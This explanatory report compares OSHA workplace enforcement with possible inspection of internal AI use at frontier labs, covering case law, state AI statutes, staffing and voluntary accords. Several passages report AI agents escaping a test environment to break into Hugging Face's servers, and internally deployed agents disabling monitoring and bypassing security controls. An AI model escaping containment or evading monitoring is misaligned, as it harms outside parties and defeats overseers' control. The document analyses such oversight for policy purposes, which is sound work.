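# Occupational safety enforcement as a model for policing AI use inside frontier labs

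## What does OSHA do, and what would it mean to police AI use inside a lab?

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) is the US federal agency that inspects workplaces and fines employers who leave their workers in danger. Congress created it with the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 (the OSH Act), which covers most private employers. In a 2016 fact sheet, OSHA put the number of worksites under its jurisdiction at roughly 7 million. A business does not need a license from OSHA to open, and the agency may never inspect it.

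A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. These companies use their own models internally to write code, run experiments and help develop the next model, sometimes for months before any customer gets access. California and New York have passed laws that affect this internal use, and the European Union's AI Act may cover it too, but the state laws don't provide for on-site inspections. OSHA has inspected private workplaces for half a century, under constitutional limits, so its record is a reasonable place to start when asking how enforcement inside a lab might work.

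### One case, from referral to settlement

To bring a case, OSHA must allege that an employer broke a rule. The rule is usually a standard, which is a specific requirement on something like machine guards or chemical exposure. When no standard covers a hazard, OSHA can use the OSH Act's general duty clause, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognized hazards likely to cause death or serious harm. OSHA relied on that clause in a dispute with Amazon over the strain of lifting packages, which went through nearly every stage of the enforcement process.

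OSHA sends inspectors first to cases of imminent danger, then to the deaths and severe injuries that employers must report, then to workers' complaints. Referrals from other agencies or the press come next, followed by the inspections that OSHA schedules itself in high-hazard industries and return visits to check on old violations. OSHA may handle a minor complaint with only a phone call and a fax, and the employer has five working days to respond. Amazon's case began with a referral from federal prosecutors in New York, according to a January 2023 news release from the U.S. Department of Labor, *Federal safety inspections at three Amazon warehouse facilities find company exposed workers*. OSHA opened inspections at warehouses in Florida, Illinois and New York State on July 18, 2022, and at three more sites two weeks later.

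On site, the inspector shows credentials, explains why OSHA picked this workplace, and walks through it with someone from management and, where the workers have a representative, that person too. The inspector also talks to employees in private and reads the injury log that OSHA makes employers keep. At Amazon the inspectors found people lifting heavy items very often, in awkward postures and over long shifts, and the company's own logs showed high rates of muscle and joint injuries. (OSHA separately cited Amazon for 14 record-keeping violations, so the logs were imperfect evidence, but they were evidence.)

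If the agency finds a violation, it issues a citation, a written charge that identifies the rule, proposes a penalty and sets a deadline for removing the hazard, which OSHA calls abatement. It must issue the citation within six months of the violation. The Department of Labor announced the citations for the first three Amazon warehouses on January 18, 2023, six months to the day after the inspections opened. The proposed penalties totaled $60,269.

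The employer then has 15 working days to respond. According to an OSHA booklet for employers (2024), it can fix the problem and pay, ask for an informal meeting with the local OSHA director to try to settle, or contest in writing the charge, the penalty or the deadline for fixing the problem. If the employer lets the 15 days pass, the citation becomes a final order that no court or agency can review. A contest goes to the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, an independent body outside the Department of Labor, where a judge holds a hearing much like a trial. The losing side can ask the full commission for review and can appeal from there to a federal court. Workers can also contest, but only the deadline for fixing the problem.

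An employer that contests a citation in good faith does not have to correct the hazard or pay the penalty until the contest is over. A contest brought by a worker does not delay either obligation.

Amazon contested the citations, and government lawyers litigated for nearly two years. The two sides settled in December 2024, when the commission's judges had ten trials scheduled for the first half of 2025. *US Department of Labor announces settlement with Amazon requiring corporate-wide ergonomic measures* lists the terms. Amazon agreed to pay $145,000, more than 90 percent of the penalties OSHA had assessed in the ergonomics citations. It also agreed to assess the risk of strain injuries at every covered site and update those assessments yearly, try engineering fixes, give workers an anonymous way to raise concerns, and meet with OSHA twice a year to review injury data. OSHA kept the right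 to make monitoring inspections, with access to documents and witnesses, at the sites where it had cited hazards. The agreement was to last two years, and either side could seek to end it after one.

Amazon, in a statement reported by Supply Chain Dive, instead emphasized that OSHA had agreed to withdraw all but one of the ergonomic citations. Both descriptions of the deal are accurate. OSHA gave up those citations in exchange for a company-wide programme covering several hundred thousand workers. A win at trial on ten separate warehouses might not have produced such a programme, although a judge had ruled that the agency could at least pursue nationwide relief. The trade fits OSHA's stated purpose, which puts correcting hazards ahead of collecting fines.

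The settlement came twenty-nine months after the first inspections, and for most of that time Amazon had no enforceable duty to remove the hazards it was disputing. It did make changes at cited sites in the meantime, including adjustable workstations and redesigned packing stations. A two-year dispute over lifting hazards is bad but tolerable, because back injuries from lifting develop slowly. A frontier lab, however, will have replaced the model in dispute several times in two years.

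### State plans

The Amazon settlement applied only where federal OSHA has jurisdiction, so it did not bind the company's warehouses in California. California runs its own programme, Cal/OSHA, under what the OSH Act calls a State plan. OSHA's *State Plans* lists 22 states and territories whose plans cover private employers. A state without an approved plan cannot enforce OSHA's standards. Federal OSHA approves each plan, pays up to half its cost and reviews it every year, and the state must keep it "at least as effective" as the federal programme. Above that minimum, a state can set its own penalty policies, and it has its own board to hear appeals. Anyone who thinks a state is running its plan badly can complain to federal OSHA.

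In workplace safety, the federal government set minimum standards first, and states could then take over regulation if they met or exceeded those standards. AI law has developed in the opposite order, with California and New York passing laws while Congress had only bills. For incident reporting, California's AI statute also reverses the roles in the State plan system. The state may designate a federal rule that it judges equivalent to or stricter than its own, and a company that follows the federal rule then counts as complying with the state one.

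### The right to refuse entry

Under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), an employer can refuse entry to an OSHA inspector who has no warrant. In September 1975 an inspector came to Barlow's, an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho, and asked to see the working areas. Bill Barlow, who ran the business, asked why and learned that nobody had complained and that the firm had come up in OSHA's selection process. He asked for a warrant and refused entry when the inspector had none. He refused again in January 1976, when the government returned with a court order, and went to court himself.

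The OSH Act authorized inspections without mentioning warrants. The Court held, five to three, that this part of the Act was unconstitutional because the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches covers business premises as well as homes. But it set a low standard for warrants. An inspector can get one by showing that the employer was selected under a general inspection plan with neutral criteria, such as the number of workers in an industry and how often the agency means to visit, even without grounds to think that this particular employer is breaking the law. OSHA can also get the warrant without telling the employer, so inspections can still be a surprise. Justice Stevens, dissenting, thought warrants were unnecessary for routine inspections and also objected to issuing them on anything less than probable cause.

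The Court recognized an exception to the warrant requirement for closely regulated industries such as liquor and firearms, where anyone entering the trade already expects close government supervision. The exception rests on a long tradition of supervision, which AI development lacks, so a law that sent inspectors into labs without warrants would be legally doubtful. Requiring warrants would probably be only a small burden in practice, because when there are only a few firms to inspect, a neutral plan to support a warrant can be as simple as visiting all of them on a fixed schedule.

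Records are harder to inspect. The Court rejected the government's argument that inspectors could go through an employer's wider files without a warrant, and added in a footnote that a warrant should define the scope of a search with some care where documents are involved. This matters more in an AI lab than in a warehouse, where most of the hazard is visible from the floor. Almost everything worth inspecting in a lab is a record of some kind (logs, test results, lists of which system has permission to do what), and whoever sought the warrant would have to describe those records in advance.

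Third, the Court held that employers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in what workers see on the job, and that workers remain free to report it. A lab employee can therefore report what a government inspector would need a warrant to see.

### What internal deployment is

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making an AI system available for use only within the organization that developed it. Later writers have adapted this definition. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) adds that a system is in development while engineers are still building it and becomes internally deployed once it is doing useful work for the company. Internal deployment can be short or permanent. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) notes that OpenAI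 had GPT-4 available in-house for six months before releasing it, and that Anthropic reported substantial internal use of Claude Opus 4.7 before its release.

The same model can be quite different inside a company than it is for customers. Companies train the customer version to refuse harmful requests, and they add content filters and usage limits. For research they often use "helpful-only" versions, which will attempt anything a user asks. Customers reach the model through a metered and logged interface, whereas staff may be able to rewrite its standing instructions or connect it to new tools. The internal model may also be allowed to do things that no company would let a customer's chatbot do, such as read the company's private code, change experimental code, start training runs, or call on other AI systems to do part of the work.

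Users, outside researchers, journalists and competitors all examine a released model, so a company would have trouble hiding a serious fault for long. Kwon and Casper argue that internal deployment involves no such scrutiny, so outsiders learn only what the company chooses to disclose. Their evidence for conditions inside the labs comes mostly from the companies' own public statements, which are about the best evidence available. Stix and colleagues also acknowledge a significant information gap in their work.

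The one exception to the silence is when an AI system acts outside the lab. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the incident (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Associated Press). Bonta calls the company's conduct a public nuisance and wants a judge to order changes in its practices and make it give up any profits from those practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified, and that it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

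The agents were being tested, so under Kwon and Casper's definition this was arguably development, not internal deployment. That distinction would have mattered little to Hugging Face. A law that covered only "use" would invite labs to argue that they were still developing the system, so an inspectorate would also need authority over testing and training. The lawsuit also draws on a case that clearly fits the definition of internal deployment, in which OpenAI reported that agents deployed inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring.

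### What the law requires of internal use

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law on September 29, 2025. AGORA, a public collection of AI laws, provides the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The act applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

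A large developer must write, publish, and comply with a safety framework that describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. Several of the required topics concern internal use. The framework must describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from using its own models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight, and how it secures the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of unreleased models. It must also explain how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding to release a model "or use it extensively internally".

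The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies in writing, though commentators usually call them quarterly. They are confidential and exempt from public records requests. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, and the state's reporting form has to include whether an incident involved internal use.

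The act requires the fuller public document, a transparency report on each new model, only when a company deploys the model. It defines "deploy" as making the model available to a third party, so a company doesn't have to publish a report on a model it uses only internally.

OSHA writes the standards that employers must follow, whereas under SB 53 the company writes its own standard and the state holds the company to it. SB 53 also bans materially false statements about the company's risks or its compliance. Its threshold of harm is much higher than OSHA's. OSHA can act over a back injury to one worker, while SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Nothing that the Associated Press reports about the Hugging Face breach comes near that threshold, although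 a prosecutor could argue that the breach revealed a risk of harm on that scale.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, has nearly the same provisions on internal use as California's SB 53. Kwon and Casper, describing the act as of January 2026, found a few differences. Unlike SB 53, it requires large developers to register with a state office and renew every two years, and it sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. It lacks California's protection for employees who report dangers, and it covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York.

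In Europe, the first question is whether the law applies to AI use inside a lab at all. The EU AI Act covers systems that a company places on the market or puts into service, and putting into service includes supplying a system "for own use", which seems to describe internal deployment. But the Act exempts systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development, and it excludes research and testing done before a system is placed on the market or put into service. A lab using its model to build the next one is the most important case, and it is difficult to classify. Kwon and Casper read the research exemption narrowly and regard this work as product development, which the Act would cover.

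General-purpose models, as distinct from the systems that companies build around them, raise a further problem because the Act's scope clause mentions them only in connection with placing on the market. However, a recital (an explanatory paragraph at the front of an EU law) treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper think most internal models would therefore come within the Act. Their readings rely heavily on earlier work by Pistillo, so the two should not count as independent opinions, and Pistillo still described the question as open in a May 2026 commentary. Even if the Act applies, Kwon and Casper expect regulators to receive mainly a high-level description of the company's processes for a purely internal model, because the detailed reports are due when a model is placed on the market.

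### The gaps in those laws

Kwon and Casper compared these three regimes with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. Their analysis of the legal texts identifies places where a company could escape oversight, but does not document any company doing so.

They first found uncertainty about scope. Neither state act defines "extensively", so the trigger could be the number of staff using a model, how long they have used it, or how much the company depends on the results. The federal bill has a more basic problem, because it would prohibit releasing a model without complying, which would not deter a company that does not plan to release it.

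Timing creates another gap. The laws assume a product with versions, which a company can assess at a fixed point, but an internal system may have no such versions. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts daily through February, with further training and new tools. By March it may be substantially more capable, yet the company has nothing to disclose at that point if its own criteria treat each change as immaterial. The next periodic summary comes later and gives only an overview.

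They treat regulators' lack of information as the most serious gap. A regulator needs to know what a company is running to establish that the law applies, but often cannot demand that information until it has established that it does. Neither state act includes a way to independently check whether the summaries are true.

The circularity seems overstated for the companies, since a firm with $500 million in revenue and the computing power to train a frontier model is not hard to find, with or without a register. But it is a real problem for the systems inside the company, as Kwon and Casper recognize, because New York's register will list developers without revealing what they run. OSHA would be in the same position if it had the address of every warehouse in the country but no right to enter.

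Kwon and Casper set out possible remedies and their drawbacks without advocating particular ones. Several would make AI law work more like OSHA, including auditable logs of changes to a system, periodic access for inspectors, and duties that depend on what a system does instead of what the company calls it. They also list penalties scaled to revenue as an enforcement option, but caution that enforcement requires knowing that a violation occurred.

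### A handful of firms, and other people's safety

Research on internal deployment has mostly drawn its models from outside workplace safety. Stix and colleagues reviewed the rules for biological agents, new chemicals, pesticides, experimental aircraft, nuclear research, drugs and medical devices. They concentrated on the first three because harm from those can spread quickly and irreversibly, as they expect harm from AI could. Kwon and Casper point to nuclear plants, where federal inspectors work on site, and to drug trials, whose protocols go to the government before testing starts. Workplace safety is on neither list. In most of those industries, the government has a say before the dangerous activity begins. SB 53 and the RAISE Act, like the OSH Act, let the activity go ahead and impose duties on whoever is doing it, so OSHA's experience may be more relevant to laws of this kind.

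However, policing a few AI labs would differ from OSHA's work in two large ways, and the first is the number of firms. Much of OSHA's design is a response to having millions of workplaces and few inspectors. This is why it ranks complaints, handles some by phone instead of visiting, and has a selection process for inspections, like the one that sent an inspector to a plumbing business in Pocatello. An agency responsible for a handful of labs wouldn't need to ration visits and could keep inspectors at every lab. Its difficulty would be understanding what those inspectors were looking at, and the companies would have far more money and expertise than the agency.

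The second difference is who gets hurt. The general duty clause protects only an employer's own employees, and only from death or serious physical harm. Nobody at OpenAI was in physical danger from the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so the clause would not have covered the incident. The difference also affects how an enforcer learns about hazards. A warehouse worker with a bad back knows about the hazard, has every reason to complain, and has a legal right to ask for an inspection. The people an AI system might harm from inside a lab are mostly outsiders who do not know the system exists, and most of the employees who do know about it are not in danger from it.

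## How many workplaces can a small inspectorate cover?

Federal OSHA had 736 inspectors in January 2026, down from 846 in February 2024. Those figures come from the Labor Department's inspector general, and Deffebach, Kapoor and Keller cite them in *Apparent Downward Trend in OSHA Enforcement* (2026). The AFL-CIO, a federation of labor unions, publishes its own count each April. Its 2026 edition, excerpted in EHS Today's *Workplace Death, Injury Rates Still Too High*, lists 618 federal inspectors and 1,033 who work for State plans. The two federal counts may differ because they were taken on different dates or because they used different definitions of an inspector.

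The AFL-CIO counts 1,651 federal and state inspectors for 155 million workers. That is one for every 93,877 workers, or about 10.7 per million, compared with one for every 54,952 in 1991. The federation's press release, which appears in Georgetown University's *Kalmanovitz practitioner fellow Debbie Berkowitz Quoted in AFL-CIO Report*, has a much lower ratio of 5.0 OSHA inspectors per million workers. That ratio evidently leaves out state inspectors. It must also use a broader federal count than 618, because 618 inspectors would be only 4.0 per million.

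### One visit every 191 years

The AFL-CIO also calculated that, for fiscal 2025, federal OSHA would need 191 years to visit every workplace once. *Dire news today, April 28, on Workers Memorial Day* (People's World, 2026) gives 181 years, probably a copying error, since the press release and EHS Today's excerpts both give 191.

The interval between inspections is the number of workplaces divided by the number of inspections a year. OSHA's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* reports 30,283 federal inspections in fiscal 2025. At that pace, the AFL-CIO's figure of 191 years implies about 5.8 million workplaces under federal OSHA's inspection (191 × 30,283 = 5,784,053). That is plausible, since the federation counts 12 million workplaces under the OSH Act and the State plans are responsible for the rest. The State plans made 38,335 inspections in the same year and would need about 160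 years to inspect each of their workplaces once.

The time needed to inspect every workplace depends heavily on what counts as a workplace. OSHA's 2016 figure was roughly 7 million worksites, which federal and state inspectors together would need about 100 years to visit. If there were 12 million, they would need about 175 years.

The federal inspection interval rose from 84 years in 1991 to 186 in 2023, according to ASSP's *10 facts about the state of workplace safety in the US*. Nearly all of the increase therefore came before the 2025 staff cuts. OSHA's plans for the following two years would lengthen the interval much further. The last row of this table assumes the number of workplaces stays at 5.8 million.

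| | Fiscal 2025 (actual) | Fiscal 2026 (planned) | Fiscal 2027 (requested) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Federal enforcement staff, including non-inspectors | 1,271 | 1,176 | 1,072 |
| Federal inspections | 30,283 | 20,855 | 22,040 |
| State plan inspections | 38,335 | 38,642 | 36,323 |
| Years for federal OSHA to visit each workplace once | 191 | 277 | 262 |

Congress may not approve these plans. The administration asked for $582 million for OSHA in fiscal 2026, and Congress provided $629 million. The administration has asked for $582 million again for 2027.

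In February 2026 six Democratic senators, citing internal OSHA statistics, wrote that inspections had fallen 20 percent, from 29,229 between April and September 2024 to 23,531 in the same months of 2025. If these inspections were counted the same way as OSHA's total for the fiscal year, fewer than 7,000 would remain for the other six months. The senators' figures must include something else as well, so the percentage is more useful than the totals.

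The AFL-CIO wants more inspectors, and an average interval of centuries between inspections helps its case. The arithmetic is correct, but few workplaces are inspected at close to the average rate. About half of federal inspections are in construction, so a roofing contractor may well be inspected. Most accountants' offices never will be, and few people would want OSHA to spend its time there.

### The argument for outreach

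The administration wants to move 39 positions and $7.3 million from enforcement to what OSHA calls compliance assistance, which means advice, training and outreach. Inspectors would offer one-to-one help during every inspection. Employers could answer certain complaints before OSHA visits, and would face lower penalties if they had acted in good faith. They could also audit themselves, and OSHA would limit its use of the results in enforcement. According to the budget request, small businesses in particular may need help to build a safety programme and may not know what help exists. OSHA would then aim its enforcement at the worst and most persistent violators.

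Employers' groups such as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce have long made a similar case. They argue that most employers want to comply, but that expecting a fine gives them a reason to avoid OSHA instead of calling it for advice.

The 191-year interval supports this argument about as well as it supports the union's. Doubling the number of federal inspectors would still leave an interval of about 95 years, so advice is all that most workplaces could get from OSHA. But employers have less reason to take the advice when a visit is less likely. Which effect is larger depends on how many injuries an inspection prevents, and on whether the employers who ask for help are the ones who need it.

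OSHA can answer the charge that it is doing less by pointing to its index of inspection work, which gives more weight to complex inspections. In fiscal 2025 it scored 83,615 against a goal of 60,122, despite making slightly fewer inspections than planned. But its goal for fiscal 2026 is 41,069, so it doesn't seem to be planning to make up for fewer visits with more thorough ones. The same budget would end a training grant programme because of "limited evidence of success". It would be fair to ask for evidence that the outreach OSHA wants to expand is successful.

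### How OSHA rations its visits

OSHA puts responding to events ahead of looking for hazards. It expects 70 to 80 percent of its inspections in fiscal 2027 to be unprogrammed, meaning prompted by a complaint, referral, injury or death. It often responds to such events without visiting the workplace. In fiscal 2025 it handled 24,162 matters by phone and fax. It carried out 3,444 inspections after severe injuries such as amputations, but in 9,334 other severe injury cases it opened a "rapid response investigation", which mostly means asking the employer to investigate and report back.

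That leaves 20 to 30 percent for programmed inspections, which OSHA schedules itself. Under the 2027 plan, that means 4,400 to 6,600 visits, or about one for every thousand workplaces in federal territory. Through its Site-Specific Targeting programme, OSHA uses the injury records that employers file to choose workplaces outside construction. It uses a separate system to choose construction sites likely to have many hazards. National and local emphasis programmes focus on a particular danger or industry for a time. In fiscal 2025, 35 percent of all inspections fell under emphasis programmes for four common hazards: falls, electrocution, moving objects that strike workers, and machinery or collapsing material that traps them.

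Targeting by injury record works only if employers send in their records, since an employer with a bad record could stay off the targeting list by not reporting it. The Labor Department's inspector general found that an average of 59 percent of establishments failed to file their required annual reports between 2016 and 2020 (*Inspector General Flags OSHA Data Gaps and Mine Emergency Readiness*, Occupational Health & Safety, 2026). OSHA couldn't tell whether a given establishment had to file, so it couldn't remind the right employers or effectively cite those that ignored the rule.

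Each year Congress attaches a condition to OSHA's funding that bars routine safety inspections of employers with ten or fewer workers in industries with below-average injury rates. OSHA can still respond to a complaint, an imminent danger, a health hazard, a death, or an accident that hospitalizes two or more people. Farms with ten or fewer employees and no temporary labor camp are exempt from all enforcement. In September 2026 the inspector general warned that OSHA might have made nearly 500 barred inspections of small employers over 14 months. OSHA reviewed 27 of the files and found that four inspections met none of the exceptions. Officials blamed coding errors for the other 23.

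Exempting firms by headcount makes some sense when the people at risk are the employees, since a firm with eight workers can injure at most eight. It would make little sense for AI, where a small team with enough computing power could build a dangerous system. SB 53 instead bases its thresholds on computing power and revenue.

### What better targeting could achieve

Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, studied how many more injuries OSHA could prevent by choosing its inspections better. Under its Site-Specific Targeting program, OSHA had assigned some inspections at random among workplaces with high injury rates. The researchers could therefore compare inspected workplaces with similar ones that, by chance, were not inspected, and estimate how many injuries each inspection prevented.

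Johnson and colleagues then used machine learning to predict which workplaces would benefit most from an inspection, and simulated what would have happened if OSHA had sent the same number of inspectors there. They estimated that OSHA could have prevented more than twice as many serious injuries as it did. A simpler rule, sending inspectors to the workplaces with the highest predicted number of injuries, would have done nearly as well. They valued either change at more than $1 billion over the decade they studied.

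The simulated gain is large and requires no extra inspectors, but the simulation leaves out how employers would react once they learned the rule. Some might report fewer injuries to avoid attention. The method also depends on injury records from many thousands of workplaces. An AI inspectorate would have no such records, and ranking only five or so companies would help it little.

### Sites that OSHA leaves alone

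Since 1982 OSHA has also saved visits through its Voluntary Protection Programs (VPP). An employer that thinks a site's safety management is exemplary can apply. OSHA sends a team to examine the site, talk to workers and check the injury records. If the team approves, OSHA removes the site from its programmed inspection lists and evaluates it again every few years. OSHA can still inspect the site after a complaint, death or serious accident. Congress requires OSHA to spend at least $3.5 million a year on VPP, and the administration wants more sites to join.

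Routine visits to exemplary plants are mostly wasted, so it is reasonable for VPP to let OSHA spend that time elsewhere. But approving and re-evaluating sites also takes staff, and skimping on that work is tempting because a larger programme looks like a success.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2009 that OSHA's controls were too weak to ensure that only qualified sites took part. The number of sites had more than doubled, from 1,039 in 2003 to 2,174 in 2008, and some had stayed in after fatal accidents linked to serious safety failings. OSHA also had not properly assessed whether the programmes worked. In 2013, the Labor Department's inspector general still found participants with above-average injury rates or citations for serious violations.

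Neither audit showed that VPP sites are generally dangerous, and most are probably safer than their competitors. But safe companies are the most likely to apply, so a low injury rate among members is weak evidence that membership made them safer.

### Mines have a legal minimum

In mining, by contrast, the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977 requires the government to inspect every underground mine in full at least four times a year and every surface mine at least twice. More dangerous mines must be inspected more often. If a mine releases more than a million cubic feet of explosive gas in a day, inspectors must make a spot check at least every five working days, at irregular intervals.

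A separate agency, the Mine Safety and Health Administration, does this work. Such a schedule is feasible only because there are thousands of mines instead of millions, and even thousands may now be too many. The AFL-CIO's 2026 report, quoted in El Semanario (2026), says the agency no longer has enough inspectors to meet the legal minimum.

The minimum still has some value when the agency misses it, because the shortfall breaks the law and Congress or an auditor can measure it, whereas federal OSHA breaks no law by taking 191 years. Discretionary inspections are also easier to cut. According to the AFL-CIO, the administration has stopped the mine agency's "impact inspections", which were extra visits, outside the required schedule, to mines with poor records.

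A law on AI labs could also set a minimum number of visits and tie it to danger, as the mining law does with gas. Inspectors might visit a lab more often while it was training a model above some level of capability, or after its agents had broken out of a test environment.

### Fifty people for five labs

Suppose a government set up an inspectorate with a staff of 50 for the roughly five frontier labs. Ten people could work full-time on each company. Federal OSHA made about 41 inspections per inspector in fiscal 2025, based on the inspector general's count of 736 inspectors. At that rate, a team of ten would inspect the same company about 400 times a year, or more than once a day. Inspecting a lab would take far longer than an OSHA inspection, but the team would have the time. If the number of labs doubled, each would still have five inspectors.

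A 50-person inspectorate would also cost little. OSHA's enforcement budget comes to about $207,000 per employee, and at that rate 50 people would cost about $10 million a year. If the inspectorate had to spend five times as much per person to compete with the labs for staff, it would cost about $52 million a year, roughly a fifth of what OSHA spends on enforcement.

So the constraint is no longer the number of companies but how much happens inside each one. Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that by September 30, 2026, OpenAI had sent notices to 100 outside organizations about "misaligned activity" by its models, such as bypassing a security control. Ten inspectors assigned to OpenAI would have had ten notices each to look into before they examined anything that had stayed inside the company. They would need to ration their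 attention much as OSHA does, but among training runs, test environments and agents' permissions instead of workplaces.

Random sampling would help with some of this. If an agent bypassed a control in one of every thousand sessions, inspectors who checked 3,000 sessions at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one case. If it happened once in a million sessions, they would need to check about three million for the same chance, which people could not do without automated tools. Sampling therefore works well for frequent problems, but to find the rare event that might matter most, inspectors would depend on the company's own monitoring and on people who know where to look.

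Resident inspectors would also depend on honest records. Mine inspectors often visited the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia before an explosion killed 29 miners there in April 2010. Federal investigators later found that managers had recorded hazards in a private set of books but left them out of the official one, and had warned people underground when inspectors arrived. A lab could hide problems far more easily if it chose which logs its inspectors saw. Two resident inspectors with the right to search the company's systems themselves might learn more than ten without it.

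Skilled inspectors would also be scarce, since few people understand these systems and the labs want to hire the same ones. Keeping inspectors independent would be a related problem. An OSHA inspector sees a different employer every week or so, whereas a lab inspector would spend years with the same engineers and might hope to work for them one day. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long its resident inspectors may stay at one power plant. An AI inspectorate could likewise rotate its inspectors among five labs, although each move would lose some knowledge of how a particular company works.

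### Who enforces the AI rules now

No US state has anything like this team of 50 for AI labs. California's SB 53 directs reports and risk summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which mainly handles disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires. It leaves lawsuits to the attorney general, whose office also handles other work, including consumer fraud and criminal appeals. The act sets no minimum staff for either office. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect at the start of 2027, places its new oversight office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers.

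The European Union has more people. In 2025 the European Commission said its AI Office had more than 125 staff. That would be ample for the five or so frontier labs if all of the staff supervised them, but the office also promotes AI research and the use of AI in industry, and it supervises many other companies.

California's investigation of OpenAI shows how a state can act without inspectors. The attorney general's office opened it in September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack. At the start of October the office announced a subpoena for more detail about the security and risks of the company's models, and in November it sued. A few determined lawyers can evidently build a case against one company, but they started after the harm and had to ask OpenAI for information that a resident inspector might already have had.

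### The White House commitments

The main federal instrument is a voluntary agreement. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now owns the AI developer xAI) signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes four steps, including setting up "robust internal controls", hiring an independent external auditor to assess whether they work, and having a committee of each company's board review the auditor's findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding". He also told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary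 "accord" on AI standards*).

The accord had no deadlines at first, but in early December the companies agreed on some with a federal task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of its board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

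OSHA's voluntary programmes are stricter than the AI companies' commitments in almost every respect. Government staff must examine a workplace before it can join VPP, whereas the AI companies joined by signing. OSHA also sets the criteria for VPP and evaluates the sites itself. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, circulated the first draft of the AI commitments before the White House meeting, and each company will write its own internal standards and choose its own auditor, whose reports will go to the company's board.

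VPP and the accord differ more in what happens when a participant falls short. OSHA can expel a workplace from VPP and put it back on the inspection list, and it can cite any workplace for violations, member or not. Membership is a reward for doing more than the law requires. There are no federal inspections from which the accord could exempt a company, and no federal safety standard for frontier models backs it, so a company that broke its promises would face embarrassment, the displeasure of the White House, and whatever state law allows.

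The accord could still do some good. An outside auditor with real access might learn more about a lab's internal use of AI than California does from a periodic summary. A board that had received a critical audit would struggle to claim later that it hadn't known. The text also leaves open turning the steps into law "over time", and legislators could then start from standards that the companies had already tried out. Critics quoted by the Associated Press, including Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubt that self-policing deserves so much faith. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the companies would have to make the commitments more specific.

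The VPP audits suggest that removing sites that fall short is a weak point. By 2013 OSHA had written criteria, its own evaluators and three decades of experience, but it still let sites with above-average injury rates or serious violations keep their status.

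## Do OSHA inspections make workplaces safer?

Inspections probably make the inspected workplace safer, though the average effect is modest. In studies that rely on random selection, injuries fall by about 4 to 9 percent over the next few years. Research on inspections that end in a penalty often finds a drop of around 20 percent, and a few studies find no effect distinguishable from chance.

OSHA often inspects workplaces where someone has just been hurt, so inspected workplaces tend to be more dangerous to begin with. Comparing them with uninspected workplaces therefore understates the benefit of inspections. Comparing the same workplace before and after an inspection overstates it, because injury rates usually fall after a bad year whether or not an inspector comes.

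### Random inspections in California

Cal/OSHA made a better comparison possible by randomly choosing some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect between 1996 and 2006. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces in the same industry and region. All were single-site firms with at least ten employees, and the average firm had only 34. After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.4 percent and their cost by 26 percent relative to the comparison group. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers examined.

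Levine (2012) explained to a House subcommittee why the study counted injuries from workers' compensation claims instead of employers' own injury logs. Inspectors often find a log incomplete and order the employer to keep a fuller one, so recorded injuries can rise after a visit even when fewer people are getting hurt. In the late 1980s, OSHA fined a few large plants millions of dollars each for poor record-keeping, and the injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants more than doubled.

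The title's claim about jobs holds up well. By 2006, 4.4 percent of the inspected firms had closed, against 5.6 percent of the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The 95 percent confidence interval for the effect on employment ran from a 0.5 percent loss to a 5.8 percent gain. The result for sales is much weaker, because the interval ran from an 8.4 percent fall to an 8.8 percent rise and so includes losses large enough to matter to a firm.

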